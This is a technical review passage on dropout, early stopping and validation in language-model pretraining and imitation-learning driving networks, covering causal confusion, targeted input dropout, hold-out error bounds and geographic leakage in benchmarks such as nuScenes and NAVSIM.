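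Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, trained language models with and without dropout. They used BERT, which fills in missing words, on a 10-billion-token collection of web text, and versions of Pythia, which predicts the next word, with 160 million and 1.4 billion weights. Models trained without dropout had lower loss on held-out text and did better on tests of grammar and question answering, but were only marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. In a separate comparison on the largest model, a drop rate of 0.3 did more harm than 0.15.

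These results apply to pretraining. When Liu, Bauer and Manning fine-tuned BERT for two or three passes over smaller data sets, they turned dropout on for every model, including those pretrained without it. They also tested how easily they could change facts stored in BERT. A gradient-based editing method succeeded more often on models pretrained without dropout, while another method showed no clear difference. They suggest that dropout makes a network store several independent copies of a fact, which would fit the original co-adaptation account. They didn't look for the copies directly.

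Dropout can sometimes help even when a network trains on each example only once. Mori and Mignacco's equations show a benefit in this setting when labels are noisy. Their networks have only two layers, so this doesn't contradict the language-model results, but it suggests that label noise matters as well as repetition. Training on driving recordings usually involves both noisy labels and repeated examples.

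### Dropout only at the start of training

Dropout may help a network fit its training data if it is active only at the start of training. Liu, Xu and colleagues compared the direction of the gradient from each small batch with that of the gradient from the whole training set. Dropout brought the two directions closer together for roughly the first 1,000 steps, then moved them further apart. According to the *STLM Engineering Report* (2024), on small language models, the argument is that early dropout prevents the model from overfitting to individual batches with unusually large gradients.

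Liu, Xu and colleagues therefore used dropout for the first 50 epochs and then switched it off. ViT-T's accuracy rose from 73.9% to 74.3%, and its training loss fell slightly. With longer training, accuracy rose from 76.3% to 76.7%. Each figure is an average of three runs, and individual runs typically varied by about 0.14 points, so the gains are small but probably real. A larger model, ViT-B, which already benefited from ordinary dropout, did not improve with this schedule.

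For larger models, they tried the reverse, using a form of dropout that skips whole blocks of layers. ViT-B reached 77.0% accuracy without it, 81.6% with it on throughout, and 82.3% when it began after 50 epochs. The model trained without it had the lowest training loss, 2.26 against about 2.8 for the other two, so it had been overfitting.

Liu, Bauer and Manning trained language models with dropout for only the first 35% of training, and these models did worse than those trained without dropout. Early dropout helped the image model ViT-T even when it lasted for half of training, so the length of the dropout phase probably doesn't explain the difference. Repetition might explain it, because the image models saw each picture hundreds of times and the language models saw each text once, but neither team compared one pass with many under otherwise equal conditions.

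## What these methods achieved in driving networks

By 2017, researchers were using heavy dropout in driving networks, along with altered images and disturbances added to the recorded steering. Because they used these measures together, it is hard to say how much dropout contributed. Later experiments, in which researchers applied dropout to a single input they suspected of being a shortcut, are more informative.

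### The recipes of 2017

In 2017, Codevilla and colleagues trained a network to follow turn commands, with drop rates of 20% after its convolutional layers and 50% after its fully connected hidden layers. The convolutional layers also had batch normalisation, which can scale its outputs wrongly once dropout is off. They also changed the training images at random, because without these changes the network had failed every trial in the second town. To teach recovery from mistakes, they sometimes pushed the steering gradually off course during recording, then trained the network on the driver's corrections but not on the pushes.

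*CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced the CARLA simulator and used the same dropout rates for its imitation-learning baseline, with no weight decay. The training data was about 14 hours of driving, 80% of it by an automated driver that could read the simulator's internal data and 20% by a person. Training took 294,000 steps of 120 frames each, or about 35 million frames, and the paper mentions no stopping rule. If the recordings had 10 frames a second, training used each frame about 70 times, which gave the network ample opportunity to memorise them.

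They then tested how often the car reached its destination in time. The table gives the percentage of successful trials.

| Task | Training conditions | New weather | New town | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 95 | 98 | 97 | 80 |
| One turn | 89 | 90 | 59 | 48 |
| Free navigation | 86 | 84 | 40 | 44 |
| Free navigation with traffic | 83 | 82 | 38 | 42 |

New weather made almost no difference, but success on the two navigation tasks fell by half or more in a new town. Dosovitskiy and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which covered four kinds of weather but only one town. Dropout and image alterations did not make up for the lack of other towns.

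The paper tested no version of the network without dropout, so the table can't show what dropout achieved. The paper does suggest that a network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) generalised poorly partly because it was trained with neither dropout nor altered images. That comparison is weak evidence, because the network's main problem was that it had barely learned to drive. Even in the training town, it reached its goal in only 7% of trials with traffic.

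### Early stopping and dropout together

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, used both early stopping and dropout. They recorded 100 hours of an automated expert driving in one town of the CARLA simulator, but trained on 10 hours by default. Their network took in one camera image, the car's speed and a turn command, and processed the image with ResNet-34, a 34-layer network pretrained on ImageNet photographs. The loss was the absolute error in the controls, because earlier work had found that it tracked driving quality better than squared error.

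They checked the error on two hours of validation driving every 20,000 training steps and stopped when it had risen three times. This is roughly Prechelt's UP rule with three rises, though with very long gaps between checks. The network processed 2.4 million frames between one check and the next. The simulator saved data ten times a second, so 10 hours of driving gave 360,000 moments. The network therefore went through the data about seven times between checks if it used one camera image per moment, or about twice if it used all three recorded views. They write that they tested "this checkpoint", which could mean the one with the lowest error or the one at which training stopped. If they meant the one at which training stopped, the tested network had trained for up to 60,000 steps after its best point.

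The only regularisation they found important was 50% dropout after the last convolutional layer. Higher rates caused underfitting, and altering the images mattered less than earlier studies had reported. The appendix compares network sizes, amounts of data and starting weights, but not dropout rates, so the size of dropout's benefit is unknown.

Both small and large networks could have problems. The eight-layer image network from 2017 was too small for the new recordings and mostly learned the stretches where the expert stood still at traffic lights. ResNet-50 drove notably worse than the shallower ResNet-34, which Codevilla and colleagues took as a sign that some kind of overfitting was still possible. All three networks were trained on the same data, with 50% dropout as the standard setting.

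They created the NoCrash benchmark for testing. A trial succeeds only if the car reaches its goal in time without a significant collision. These are the success rates, in percent, of the network trained on 10 hours of driving.

| Traffic | Training conditions | New weather | New town | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 97 | 96 | 66 | 90 |
| Regular | 83 | 77 | 49 | 56 |
| Dense | 42 | 47 | 23 | 24 |

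On empty streets, success fell from 97% to 90% in a new town with new weather, but the 90% overstates how well the network coped with unfamiliar streets. In the same new town under the familiar kinds of weather, success was only 66%, mostly because the car hit static objects or ran out of time. The paper notes that others had also seen better results in new weather, but doesn't explain why. Shadows may be partly responsible, because three of the four training conditions had clear skies, while both new ones were at sunset, during or just after rain.

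Traffic lowered success more than new surroundings did. Even in the training town, the network failed in more than half of the dense-traffic trials. Neither dropout nor stopping training at a better point seems likely to fix this. NoCrash doesn't count running a red light as a failure unless it leads to a collision. On empty streets, the network crossed 47% of traffic lights on red in the training conditions and 64% in the new town and weather.

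The 2017 network scored much lower on the same benchmark, with 79%, 60% and 21% in the training conditions and 24%, 13% and 2% in the new town and weather. The newer network's improvement is weak evidence of what regularisation contributed, because that network also had a different architecture, loss function and training set, and started from ImageNet weights.

Codevilla and colleagues measured the effect of a single change to the training objective, in which the image layers learned to predict the car's speed as well as to help produce the controls. The second task raised success from 28% to 42% in dense traffic under the training conditions, and from 66% to 90% on empty streets in the new town and weather. They describe its effect as regularisation, though it gives the network something extra to learn and does not limit the weights or the training time.

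### Why ten hours could beat a hundred

Codevilla and colleagues trained networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving data, using four random seeds for each amount (a seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the frames). Training on 10 hours gave the best results on most tasks, even though more data from the same source normally reduces overfitting.

In a comparison of one network trained on 10 hours of data with one trained on 100, the extra data did harm in the new town and weather. Success on empty streets there was 91% with 10 hours and 55% with 100. The extra data raised the share of trials that ran out of time from 4% to 42%, while collisions became slightly rarer. In the training conditions, the two networks performed about equally, at 97% and 96% on empty streets and 43% and 42% in dense traffic.

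The network trained on 100 hours still drove well in conditions like those of its recordings, so it had not overfitted in the narrow sense. Codevilla and colleagues blame a lack of variety in the recordings. All 100 hours came from the same 2.9 km of road, and the researchers noticed that the car reacted better to vehicles whose model and colour were common in the data. The result also depended on the starting weights. Without ImageNet pretraining, 100 hours gave the highest success rates, but these were lower than the best rates with pretraining and less data.

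The random seed alone could change how a network drove. In dense traffic, one of two networks trained with the same settings and data ran into the back of other cars, while the other stopped when there was no threat. Codevilla and colleagues trained the same network 12 times and estimated that success could vary by up to 42% in tasks with traffic. Starting from ImageNet weights reduced this variation from 23% to 4% on empty streets, but only from 42% to 38% in dense traffic. The margins of error for the main NoCrash results, mostly two points or less, come from retesting the same trained network, so they don't include variation between seeds. A difference of a few points between two regularisation settings in dense traffic could therefore be due to the seed.

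### The inertia problem

Many of the timeouts happened because a car that had stopped, at a red light for example, never moved off again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem, and they counted it whenever the car applied no throttle for at least the last eight seconds before the time limit. The problem became more frequent as the training set grew.

A network can learn from the recordings to keep a stopped car stopped. A 20-second wait at a red light, saved ten times a second, gives 200 frames with the car stationary and the throttle at zero. Perhaps two more frames show the car still stationary but the expert already pressing the throttle. A network that predicts zero throttle whenever the speed is zero is right in 99% of these frames without using the color of the light.

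The loss function can make this worse. If a network predicts throttle from speed alone, it minimizes average absolute error by predicting the median of the recorded throttle values, which is exactly zero here. Switching to squared error would not solve the problem, because the best prediction would then be the mean, which is only slightly above zero and would hardly move a car.

Leaving out the speed would create a different problem, because a network that receives a single image couldn't determine whether to speed up or slow down. Predicting the speed from the image was meant to make the network less dependent on the speed input without removing it. This raised success rates substantially, but some cars still stopped and never started again.

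### Causal confusion

The inertia problem is a case of causal confusion, in which a network trained by imitation treats something that accompanies the expert's action as its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network whose input includes the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. This predicts the recordings well, since the light stays on for as long as the expert brakes. When the network drives, the light is off until the car brakes, so the car never starts braking. A network with the dashboard masked out has to rely on its view of the road and drives better.

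The expert's previous action generally affects the network's current input and resembles the expert's next action. Any trace of the previous action, whether in the car's speed, a dashboard light or the car's recent path, therefore predicts the next one. Once the network is driving, the trace reflects the network's own previous action and no longer indicates what an expert would do.

de Haan and colleagues demonstrated this in five simple control tasks and video games by adding the previous action to the input. Networks with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to do as well as networks without it, or never did as well. They also cite an earlier driving experiment in a photorealistic video game. The network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than the one that didn't, but it had about twice as many collisions.

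### Which input to drop

Ordinary dropout drops every unit in a layer with the same probability. A linear model shows why the choice of input to drop can matter more than how often it is dropped. Suppose the model predicts braking from an image cue, such as the distance to a stop line, and from the car's past deceleration. The correct braking varies with a spread of 1, and the image cue equals the correct braking plus a random error with a spread of 0.3. In the recordings, past deceleration has a smaller error, with a spread of 0.1, because the expert has usually begun to brake already.

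With a keep probability of 0.5, dropout adds a penalty equal to the squared weight times the average squared input, as in the linear case earlier, but only for the inputs it acts on. The table gives the best weights for each choice. The error is the mean squared error on recordings, with dropout switched off. The last column shows how hard the car brakes, on average, if it has not begun to slow down, so past deceleration is zero.

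| Dropout on | Weight on image cue | Weight on past deceleration | Error on recordings | Share of correct braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.009 | 10% |
| Image cue | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.010 | 1% |
| Both | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.134 | 30% |
| Past deceleration | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.071 | 85% |

Dropping past deceleration makes the model use the image and brake almost as hard as it should. Its error on recordings is eight times as large, so choosing between these models by validation error would select one that hardly brakes. Dropping only the image cue makes the model depend even more on past deceleration, because that input is always there.

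The 2019 network resembled this last case. It applied 50% dropout to features from the camera image, while the measured speed entered through a separate branch for which the paper mentions no dropout. If a deep network responds to dropout as the linear model does, dropout made this one rely more on speed and so contributed to the inertia problem. Codevilla and colleagues did not test this, and a deep network has other ways to compensate for missing features.

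### Dropping past motion

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) applied dropout to the car's past positions. The network, developed at Waymo, took in a top-down drawing of the scene instead of a camera image. The drawing showed the road, the route, the traffic lights, other road users and a trail of points marking the car's positions over the previous eight seconds. The training set had about 26 million examples, or about 60 days of driving.

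The researchers feared that the network would simply continue the trail of the car's past positions. It might learn to stop at a stop sign only when the trail showed the car slowing down, and then never stop when it drove the car itself. They therefore erased the trail in a random half of the training examples, leaving only the car's current position, so that the network had to find the reason for the next movement elsewhere in the drawing.

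This does not force the network to give up the shortcut. Unlike the linear model, a deep network can detect that the trail is missing. It could learn to use the stop sign only when there is no trail and otherwise continue the trail, which is always present on the road. To check for this kind of error, Bansal and colleagues ran their final network through 20 simulated scenarios with and without stop signs, and 20 with and without other vehicles. It behaved correctly in all of them. These tests covered only two causes of braking, but they are more direct evidence than a low prediction error.

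All the networks compared had past-motion dropout, so the experiments don't show how much it contributed. The basic network, which only imitated the expert, handled stop signs, red lights and lane following in simple scenarios. But dropout was not enough for it to recover when placed off-centre and at an angle on the approach to a curve, and it failed in all 20 trials. Two networks that had also trained on artificially displaced paths recovered in half of the trials, and two that had trained on such paths and put less weight on imitation recovered in all 20.

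### Dropping the imitation loss

Bansal and colleagues also applied dropout to part of the loss. Their imitation loss rewarded staying close to the expert's path, while other losses penalised overlap with other vehicles, leaving the road or straying from the intended route. They set the imitation loss to zero for a random half of the examples, so those examples affected the weights only through the other losses. They compared this "imitation dropout" with multiplying the imitation loss by 0.5 for every example.

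The difference was large in one test, where the car had to pass a vehicle parked at the side of a narrow street. With imitation dropout, the car collided in 2 of 20 scenarios, while with all the other networks, including the one with the halved loss, it collided in about half. But the halved loss worked better when the car came up behind a slower one, because with imitation dropout the car sometimes tried to squeeze past and grazed the edge of the road.

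Halving the imitation loss and using imitation dropout give the same average loss, so it is not obvious why the results should differ. If L is the imitation loss and E is the sum of the other losses, halving the imitation loss gives 0.5L + E. Imitation dropout gives L + E for half of the examples and E for the rest, which also averages 0.5L + E. Dropping a loss term at random therefore only makes the gradients noisier, whereas dropping an input changes the average loss, as the linear example shows. The noise may have helped the network find better weights. The two networks may also have differed by chance, as the 2019 networks did when only the seed changed. Bansal and colleagues report no repeat runs with other seeds.

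### Dropout guided by a driver's gaze

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Gaze Training by Modulated Dropout Improves Imitation Learning*, used human attention to decide which parts of the image to drop. They recorded where a driver looked while driving in TORCS, a racing and highway simulator, and trained one network to predict a gaze map from the image. The map then set the dropout in a second network, which had the layout of NVIDIA's 2016 steering network. If g is the gaze value at a position, scaled from 0 to 1, and d is the highest drop rate, the keep probability there is

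1 − d(1 − g)

With d = 0.7, features at the centre of the driver's gaze always stay on, while those far from it stay on 30% of the time. Chen and colleagues applied this dropout after the first two convolutional layers.

One of the few direct tests of drop rates in a driving network was part of a study comparing ordinary dropout with gaze-guided dropout. The networks were trained on about 40,000 images from two tracks and tested on new drives there and on three other tracks. Maximum drop rates from 0.1 to 0.8 were tried for each method before the two were compared. Raising the rate of ordinary dropout made little difference and slightly increased the error on the unfamiliar tracks, whereas raising the rate of gaze-guided dropout reduced that error. On the familiar tracks, both methods gave an average steering error of about three degrees.

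Gaze-guided dropout at its chosen rate of 0.7 had a 23.5% lower steering error on the unfamiliar tracks than ordinary dropout at its chosen rate of 0.1. In closed-loop driving, the average distance between infractions, such as leaving the lane or hitting another car, rose from 0.40 to 0.61 km with other cars on the road and from 0.48 to 0.79 km without them. The share of successful overtakes rose from 67.6% to 88.9%. Despite these gains, the car still averaged more than one infraction per kilometre.

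The gains are hard to attribute to dropout alone, for two reasons. First, Chen and colleagues chose the drop rates by average error over all five tracks, including the three they used to measure performance on new roads. This probably favoured the gaze version, whose results depended much more on the rate. Second, the gaze map is still used after training, when it multiplies each feature by its keep probability. The network therefore still receives information about where a driver would look, which a network with ordinary dropout never gets. The gaze map itself was useful, whether as regularisation or as extra information, because a version that always favoured the centre of the image did worse on unfamiliar tracks.

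### Dropping the car's own state

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023) give the clearest comparison in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*. Their planner, PlanTF, takes in a map, traffic lights and the tracked positions of other road users, and outputs a path for the next eight seconds. They trained it on up to a million frames from nuPlan, a collection of 1,300 hours of real driving in four cities, and tested it in nuPlan's simulator.

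The first experiments varied the information the planner received about its own car. Versions that received the car's past motion matched the recorded driving best but drove far worse than versions that received only its present state. The present state could also cause errors. In one left turn, changing the measured steering angle from 0.15 to 0.5 radians made the planner plot a path off the road.

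Cheng and colleagues kept speed, acceleration and steering angle as inputs because a safe and comfortable path depends on them. They converted each value into a separate vector and combined the vectors with an attention layer, which computes a weighted mix of its inputs. During training, they randomly dropped whole vectors, but never those for position or heading. The table shows scores out of 100 on randomly chosen scenarios. Other vehicles repeat their recorded movements in the second-to-last column and react to the car in the last.

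| What the planner knows about its own car | Open-loop | Closed-loop, recorded traffic | Closed-loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past motion | 90.3 | 61.0 | 59.9 |
| Position and heading | 81.1 | 86.0 | 79.4 |
| Position, heading, speed, acceleration and steering | 88.6 | 83.2 | 74.8 |
| The same, with state dropout | 87.1 | 86.5 | 80.6 |

State dropout improved the closed-loop scores by 3.3 and 5.8 points. Elsewhere the paper lists the second score without dropout as 77.5 instead of 74.8, which would reduce the second gain to 3.1 points. On a harder set of scenarios, chosen because a leading rule-based planner did badly on them, the gains were 5.1 and 2.7 points.

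Compared with leaving out the extra values, state dropout improved closed-loop scores on the random scenarios by only about one point or less. On the harder scenarios, it scored 4.2 points better with recorded traffic and 1.4 points worse with reacting traffic. It improved open-loop scores more consistently, by at least six points on the random scenarios and nearly twelve on the hard ones. The planner could still use its speed and steering angle to match human driving without depending on them so much that it drove badly.

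State dropout also worked best when combined with training on displaced positions. Cheng and colleagues randomly shifted the car's recorded state and redrew the scene from the new position, so that the planner learned to return to the expert's path. In closed-loop tests with recorded traffic, this raised the score of the planner with state dropout from 77.3 to 86.5. A planner that received the car's speed and acceleration but had no state dropout improved only from 80.7 to 81.8. Their explanation is that a planner that mainly extrapolates from its own motion gains little from examples of recovery.

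### When nobody suspects the shortcut

ChauffeurNet and PlanTF both required designers to identify inputs that might mislead the network. Bansal and colleagues guessed that the trail would do so, while Cheng and colleagues measured what happened when they removed each value. The gaze method doesn't require this step, but it relies on the assumption that whatever matters lies close to where the driver looks, so an object that an expert notices in peripheral vision gets a high drop rate.

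One could instead drop each input at random, in the hope that the network learns to rely on the real causes. When de Haan and colleagues tried this, it helped in both of their simple control tasks but in only one of their three video games. They explain that a network trained this way in effect averages over all possible sets of causes, including the wrong ones.

Their own method picks one set of inputs. They train a network with random subsets of its inputs masked and tell it which inputs are missing. They let it act with different masks, record the total reward for each attempt, and use linear regression to estimate which inputs raise the reward. After tens of attempts, the method identified the right inputs in both control tasks. In two of the three games, the resulting network did as well as one that had never seen the misleading input.

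*Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving (2021)*, which proposes a different causal method for the inertia problem, argues that the computation this search needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Thirty inputs have about a billion possible subsets, but the regression avoids trying them all by assuming that each input contributes to the reward independently, so it estimates only 30 numbers. The greater obstacle for driving seems to be that the method must act with bad masks, which means letting a car drive with many faulty versions of the network. This is practical only in a simulator. The method also needs inputs that each represent a separate property of the scene, and these are hard to extract from a camera image of a busy street.

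Causal confusion is still a research problem. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees (2026)* still uses the brake light as its driving example, and describes the road hazard as a hidden common cause that makes the expert brake and the light come on. This suggests that aimed dropout also requires the camera to record what the expert reacted to. If the hazard is visible in the image, dropping the brake light pushes the network to look for it. But if the expert reacted to something the camera never recorded, such as a siren, the network has no better cue to use, and dropping the light only makes its predictions worse.

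## What a validation set taken from driving logs can show

Engineers usually set early stopping, weight limits and dropout by validation error, so how well these controls work depends on how well the held-out recordings represent the driving the network will do later. A mathematical guarantee exists for held-out data, but driving logs often don't meet its conditions.

### The hold-out bound

Suppose a network is fixed without using the n validation examples, which are drawn independently from the conditions in which the car will drive. Suppose also that the loss on each example lies between 0 and 1, such as the share of frames in which the steering is more than two degrees off. The network's validation error is its average loss on these examples, and its true error is its average loss over all driving in those conditions. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the two differ by more than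 ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²).

For k networks, the chance that at least one of them is off by more than ε is at most k times as large. Setting 2k·exp(−2nε²) equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, all k validation errors are within ε of the true errors. So the network with the lowest validation error has a true error at most 2ε above the lowest true error among the k networks. Adding candidates raises ε slowly because k appears inside a logarithm. At δ = 0.05, going from one network to 20 raises ε by about 35%.

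The checkpoints of a single run count as fixed networks if gradient descent used only the training frames, because they would then have been the same whatever the validation frames contained. A stopping rule affects only how many checkpoints are made, so k should be the largest number of checks the run could have had, even if it stopped sooner. The checkpoints no longer count as fixed if validation error feeds back into training, for example through a schedule that lowers the learning rate when validation error levels off.

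### How many independent examples are in two hours?

A two-hour validation set has 72,000 frames at 10 frames a second. If the frames were independent, ε would be 0.005 for one network at δ = 0.05. But neighbouring frames are so alike that a network that misjudges one will usually misjudge the next. If only the 360 twenty-second segments are independent, and each segment's average loss counts as one example, ε is 0.072 for one network and 0.096 when choosing among 20 checkpoints. A chosen checkpoint with a validation error of 0.10 could then have a true error of almost 0.20.

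The effective sample size is the number of independent examples that would give an equally precise average. If the losses on any two of the m frames in a segment have correlation ρ, then N frames are worth

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 200 frames per segment, a correlation of 1 gives 360, and even a correlation of 0.1 gives only about 3,400.

Twenty seconds may also be too short, since segments from one drive share a driver, a route and the weather. If the two hours came from eight drives and only whole drives were independent, ε would be 0.48, and the bound would give almost no information. The bound is wide because it allows for the most widely spread losses possible. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, estimated the uncertainty from the data instead. They resampled whole drives with replacement 2,000 times and recomputed the scores each time.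 On 22 drives in Pittsburgh, one planner scored 10.8 points out of 100 higher when its training set included that city, with a 95% interval from 7.7 to 15.0. However, resampling can't add kinds of driving that none of the 22 drives contained.

### Failures too rare to appear

Suppose a network gets through all 360 segments without a serious error. If its chance of failing in a segment is p, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^360. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.8%, so at 95% confidence the test can't rule out a failure rate of 0.8% per segment, or one failure in every 40 minutes of driving. If the engineer picked this network from 20 checkpoints because it had no failures, the upper limit on p doubles to about 1.7%.

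Ruling out a given failure rate generally takes about three times as much failure-free driving as the average interval between failures at that rate. Showing that a network fails less than once in 1,000 hours would take about 3,000 hours of held-out recordings without a failure. A validation set may also miss rare situations entirely. If something happens once in 100 hours, a two-hour set has only a 2% chance of containing it, so validation error is unlikely to reflect whether the network learned to handle it.

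### Tuning against the same recordings

Repeated tuning differs from choosing a checkpoint because the validation results influence which network the engineer builds next. Suppose an engineer tries 100 small changes to the settings, none of which affects the true error. Each one shifts the measured validation error by a random amount with a spread of 0.002. Adopting only the best-looking change makes the error look about 0.005 too low. If the engineer instead keeps every change that seemed to help, about 50 of them, and their effects add up, the error looks about 0.08 too low. This error is larger because the engineer has used the validation data to choose among 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of changes instead of 100 fixed candidates.

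The damage depends on how much the engineer learns from each trial. If the engineer learns only whether the network beat the previous best in each of ten trials, there are at most 2¹⁰ possible final networks, and ε for 360 segments is 0.12. If the engineer sees each error to three decimal places, there could be about 10³⁰, and ε is 0.32.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) bases a method on this idea. Analysts can do anything with the training data but can query the held-out data only through an algorithm, and the guarantee holds because the whole exchange can be described briefly. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses this method can handle grows only with the square of the size of the held-out set. Measuring that size as 72,000 frames instead of 360 segments would therefore overstate the number by a factor of 40,000. It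 is simpler to leave the test set unused until the end.

### When near-copies sit on both sides of the split

Leakage breaks the conditions less visibly. The training set contains near-copies of the validation frames, even though it excludes the frames themselves. If an engineer randomly assigns four-fifths of the frames to training, a validation frame from the middle of a drive has a 96% chance of having at least one of its two neighbours in the training set. A network could then score well by copying the steering from the most similar frame it had memorised.

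Assigning each drive entirely to the training set or the validation set keeps neighbouring frames from being split between the two, but separate drives along the same road can still appear in both. A network can still learn that a certain shopfront comes just before a left-hand bend.

When validation frames show places from the training set, early stopping favours networks that have memorised those places. In a hypothetical run, 80% of the validation frames show such places, and the network's error on them equals its training error.

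| Check | Training error | Error in new places | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.204 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.088 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.068 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.058 |

The error in new places is lowest at the third check, but validation error falls throughout, so a rule that stops training when validation error rises would not end the run. The engineer gets the fifth checkpoint, which has an error of 0.21 in new places, instead of the third, which has an error of 0.16. Choosing a dropout rate or decay strength by validation error similarly favours weaker settings, because stronger ones raise the error on memorised places. Hubbertz, Han and Meisen (2026), in *Failure Modes for Deep Learning-Based Online Mapping*, call early stopping, weight decay and dropout insufficient against memorised locations, although they did not test these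 methods.

### How much leakage inflated mapping scores

Overlap between the places in the training and validation sets first drew attention in online mapping, where a network predicts the lane lines, road edges and crossings around the car from its sensors. Many driving networks learn this as an extra task. *StreamMapNet* (2023) found that 85% of the validation area in nuScenes, a set of 1,000 short recordings from Boston and Singapore, also appeared in the training set. On a split with much less overlap, scores fell by about half.

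Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023) found in *Localization Is All You Evaluate* that 79.4% of validation frames and 85.5% of test frames in nuScenes were within five metres of a training frame. For Argoverse 2, which covers six American cities, the figures were 45.0% and 41.9%. The original splits separated recordings by time, which suits object detection, but the cars had repeatedly driven the same few square kilometres.

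"Localization Is All You Evaluate" assigned different parts of the same cities to training, validation and test, and retrained several published mapping networks. With the new splits, the mean average precision of MapTRv2, a camera-based network, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 on nuScenes and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2. This score gives credit for lines predicted close to the real ones. On the original nuScenes split, networks had even drawn roads hidden behind trucks.

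Another of their experiments connects leakage with effective sample size. They trained MapTRv2 on four times as many nuScenes frames, taken from between the usual ones, for about the same number of steps. The extra frames mostly helped the network memorise places, raising its score by up to 24.9 points on the original split but by at most 0.7 on the geographic one.

Leakage also changed some conclusions about design. Adding depth estimation to the network's training had seemed to help on the original nuScenes split but made no significant difference on the new one. However, the ranking of the networks and the best settings in a hyperparameter search stayed largely the same, so a leaky validation set doesn't always lead to the wrong choice.

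In these comparisons, a new split also changes the test frames, and the new frames may be harder. *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026) avoids this problem by dividing the original nuScenes validation set according to its overlap with the training area. Its network scored 87.2 inside that area and 54.0 outside it, but only 283 of the 6,019 frames were outside. The gap is also probably larger than it would be with cameras alone, because the network received aerial photographs, which are identical on every visit to a place.

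Places far from the training data tend to have less familiar road layouts, so Hubbertz and colleagues compared near and far frames whose layouts were equally familiar. The typical error in the shape of the predicted lines was still 7% to 57% higher far from the training data, depending on the network and data set. Memorised places and unfamiliar road shapes therefore each explain part of the drop in scores.

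### Driving planners that remember places

Poh and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens in path planning, using NAVSIM, a benchmark built from the nuPlan recordings. The network receives a recorded scene and plans the next four seconds. The score, out of 100, penalises collisions and leaving the road and rewards progress. In the standard split, 89.6% of test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene, and 83.8% of the validation set also overlaps with the training set.

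Each planner was trained once on the standard split and once on a geographic split, and the two versions were then compared on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither had seen in training.

| Planner | Input | Standard split | Geographic split | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | Cameras and lidar | 87.45 | 81.39 | 6.1 |
| Latent TransFuser | Cameras | 81.02 | 77.19 | 3.8 |
| DrivoR | Cameras | 93.16 | 89.72 | 3.4 |
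| Ego-MLP | Car's own motion only | 64.34 | 62.82 | 1.5 |

Ego-MLP can't recognise a place, so its drop in score indicates how much the change of training data matters by itself. DiffusionDrive's score dropped by 6.9 points where a training drive in the standard split had passed within five metres in the same direction, and by only 0.7 points elsewhere. DiffusionDrive scored almost the same on its own training scenes under the two splits, at 93.8 and 93.3, so training error didn't reveal the problem. Poh and colleagues didn't use validation data to choose models, so the memorising came from ordinary training and not from a stopping rule that relied on misleading validation scores.

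Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) had reached the opposite conclusion in *Driving on Memory*. When they removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data, its score on Pittsburgh scenes rose from 39.0 to 42.7. But they used a newer version of NAVSIM, in which part of the test shows computer-rendered views from positions off the recorded path. When Poh and colleagues left out Pittsburgh and tested on recorded scenes, DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser each lost about 11 points there and less than one point in other cities. They didn't repeat this test with DrivoR. A validation set normally contains recorded frames, and for these the evidence from Poh and colleagues is stronger, because it compares visited with unvisited places and includes a planner without sensors. It is still unknown whether memorised places also help on rendered views.

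Löwens and colleagues also showed that a geographic split doesn't rule out high scores from a network that can't see other vehicles. They replaced DrivoR's camera images with stored impressions from earlier drives past the same spot, which contain the road but not the current traffic. On the original version of NAVSIM, DrivoR scored 91.1 with the stored impressions, 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with neither. A high score on short recorded scenes can therefore come from the road layout and the car's initial motion.

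### Choosing what to hold out

| Held out | What a low validation error indicates | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random frames | The network can fill in between near-copies | No data lost, but no evidence about new drives |
| Whole drives | It copes with new traffic and light, mostly on known roads | Little data, but few independent units |
| Roads or districts | It copes with new streets in a known city | Discarded border areas and a changed mix of roads |
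| Whole cities | It copes with new layouts, signs and driving habits | Often a third or more of the data |
| Later dates | It copes with roadworks, new seasons and other changes | The most recent recordings |

Splitting driving logs by date can still leave the same roads in both the training and validation sets, as the original nuScenes and Argoverse 2 splits show. To test a network on both later dates and new roads, an engineer has to hold out later recordings from roads that are not in the training set, and discard or set aside recordings that are only later or only from different roads.

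Holding out whole drives is often considered enough for detecting vehicles and pedestrians. *Polymap* (2025) argues that having the same roads in the training and validation sets does no harm for this task, because different objects appear on them at different times. Poh and colleagues' results cast some doubt on this. Under a geographic split of nuScenes, the SparseDrive planner's detection score fell from 0.418 to 0.328, although the test scenes also changed.

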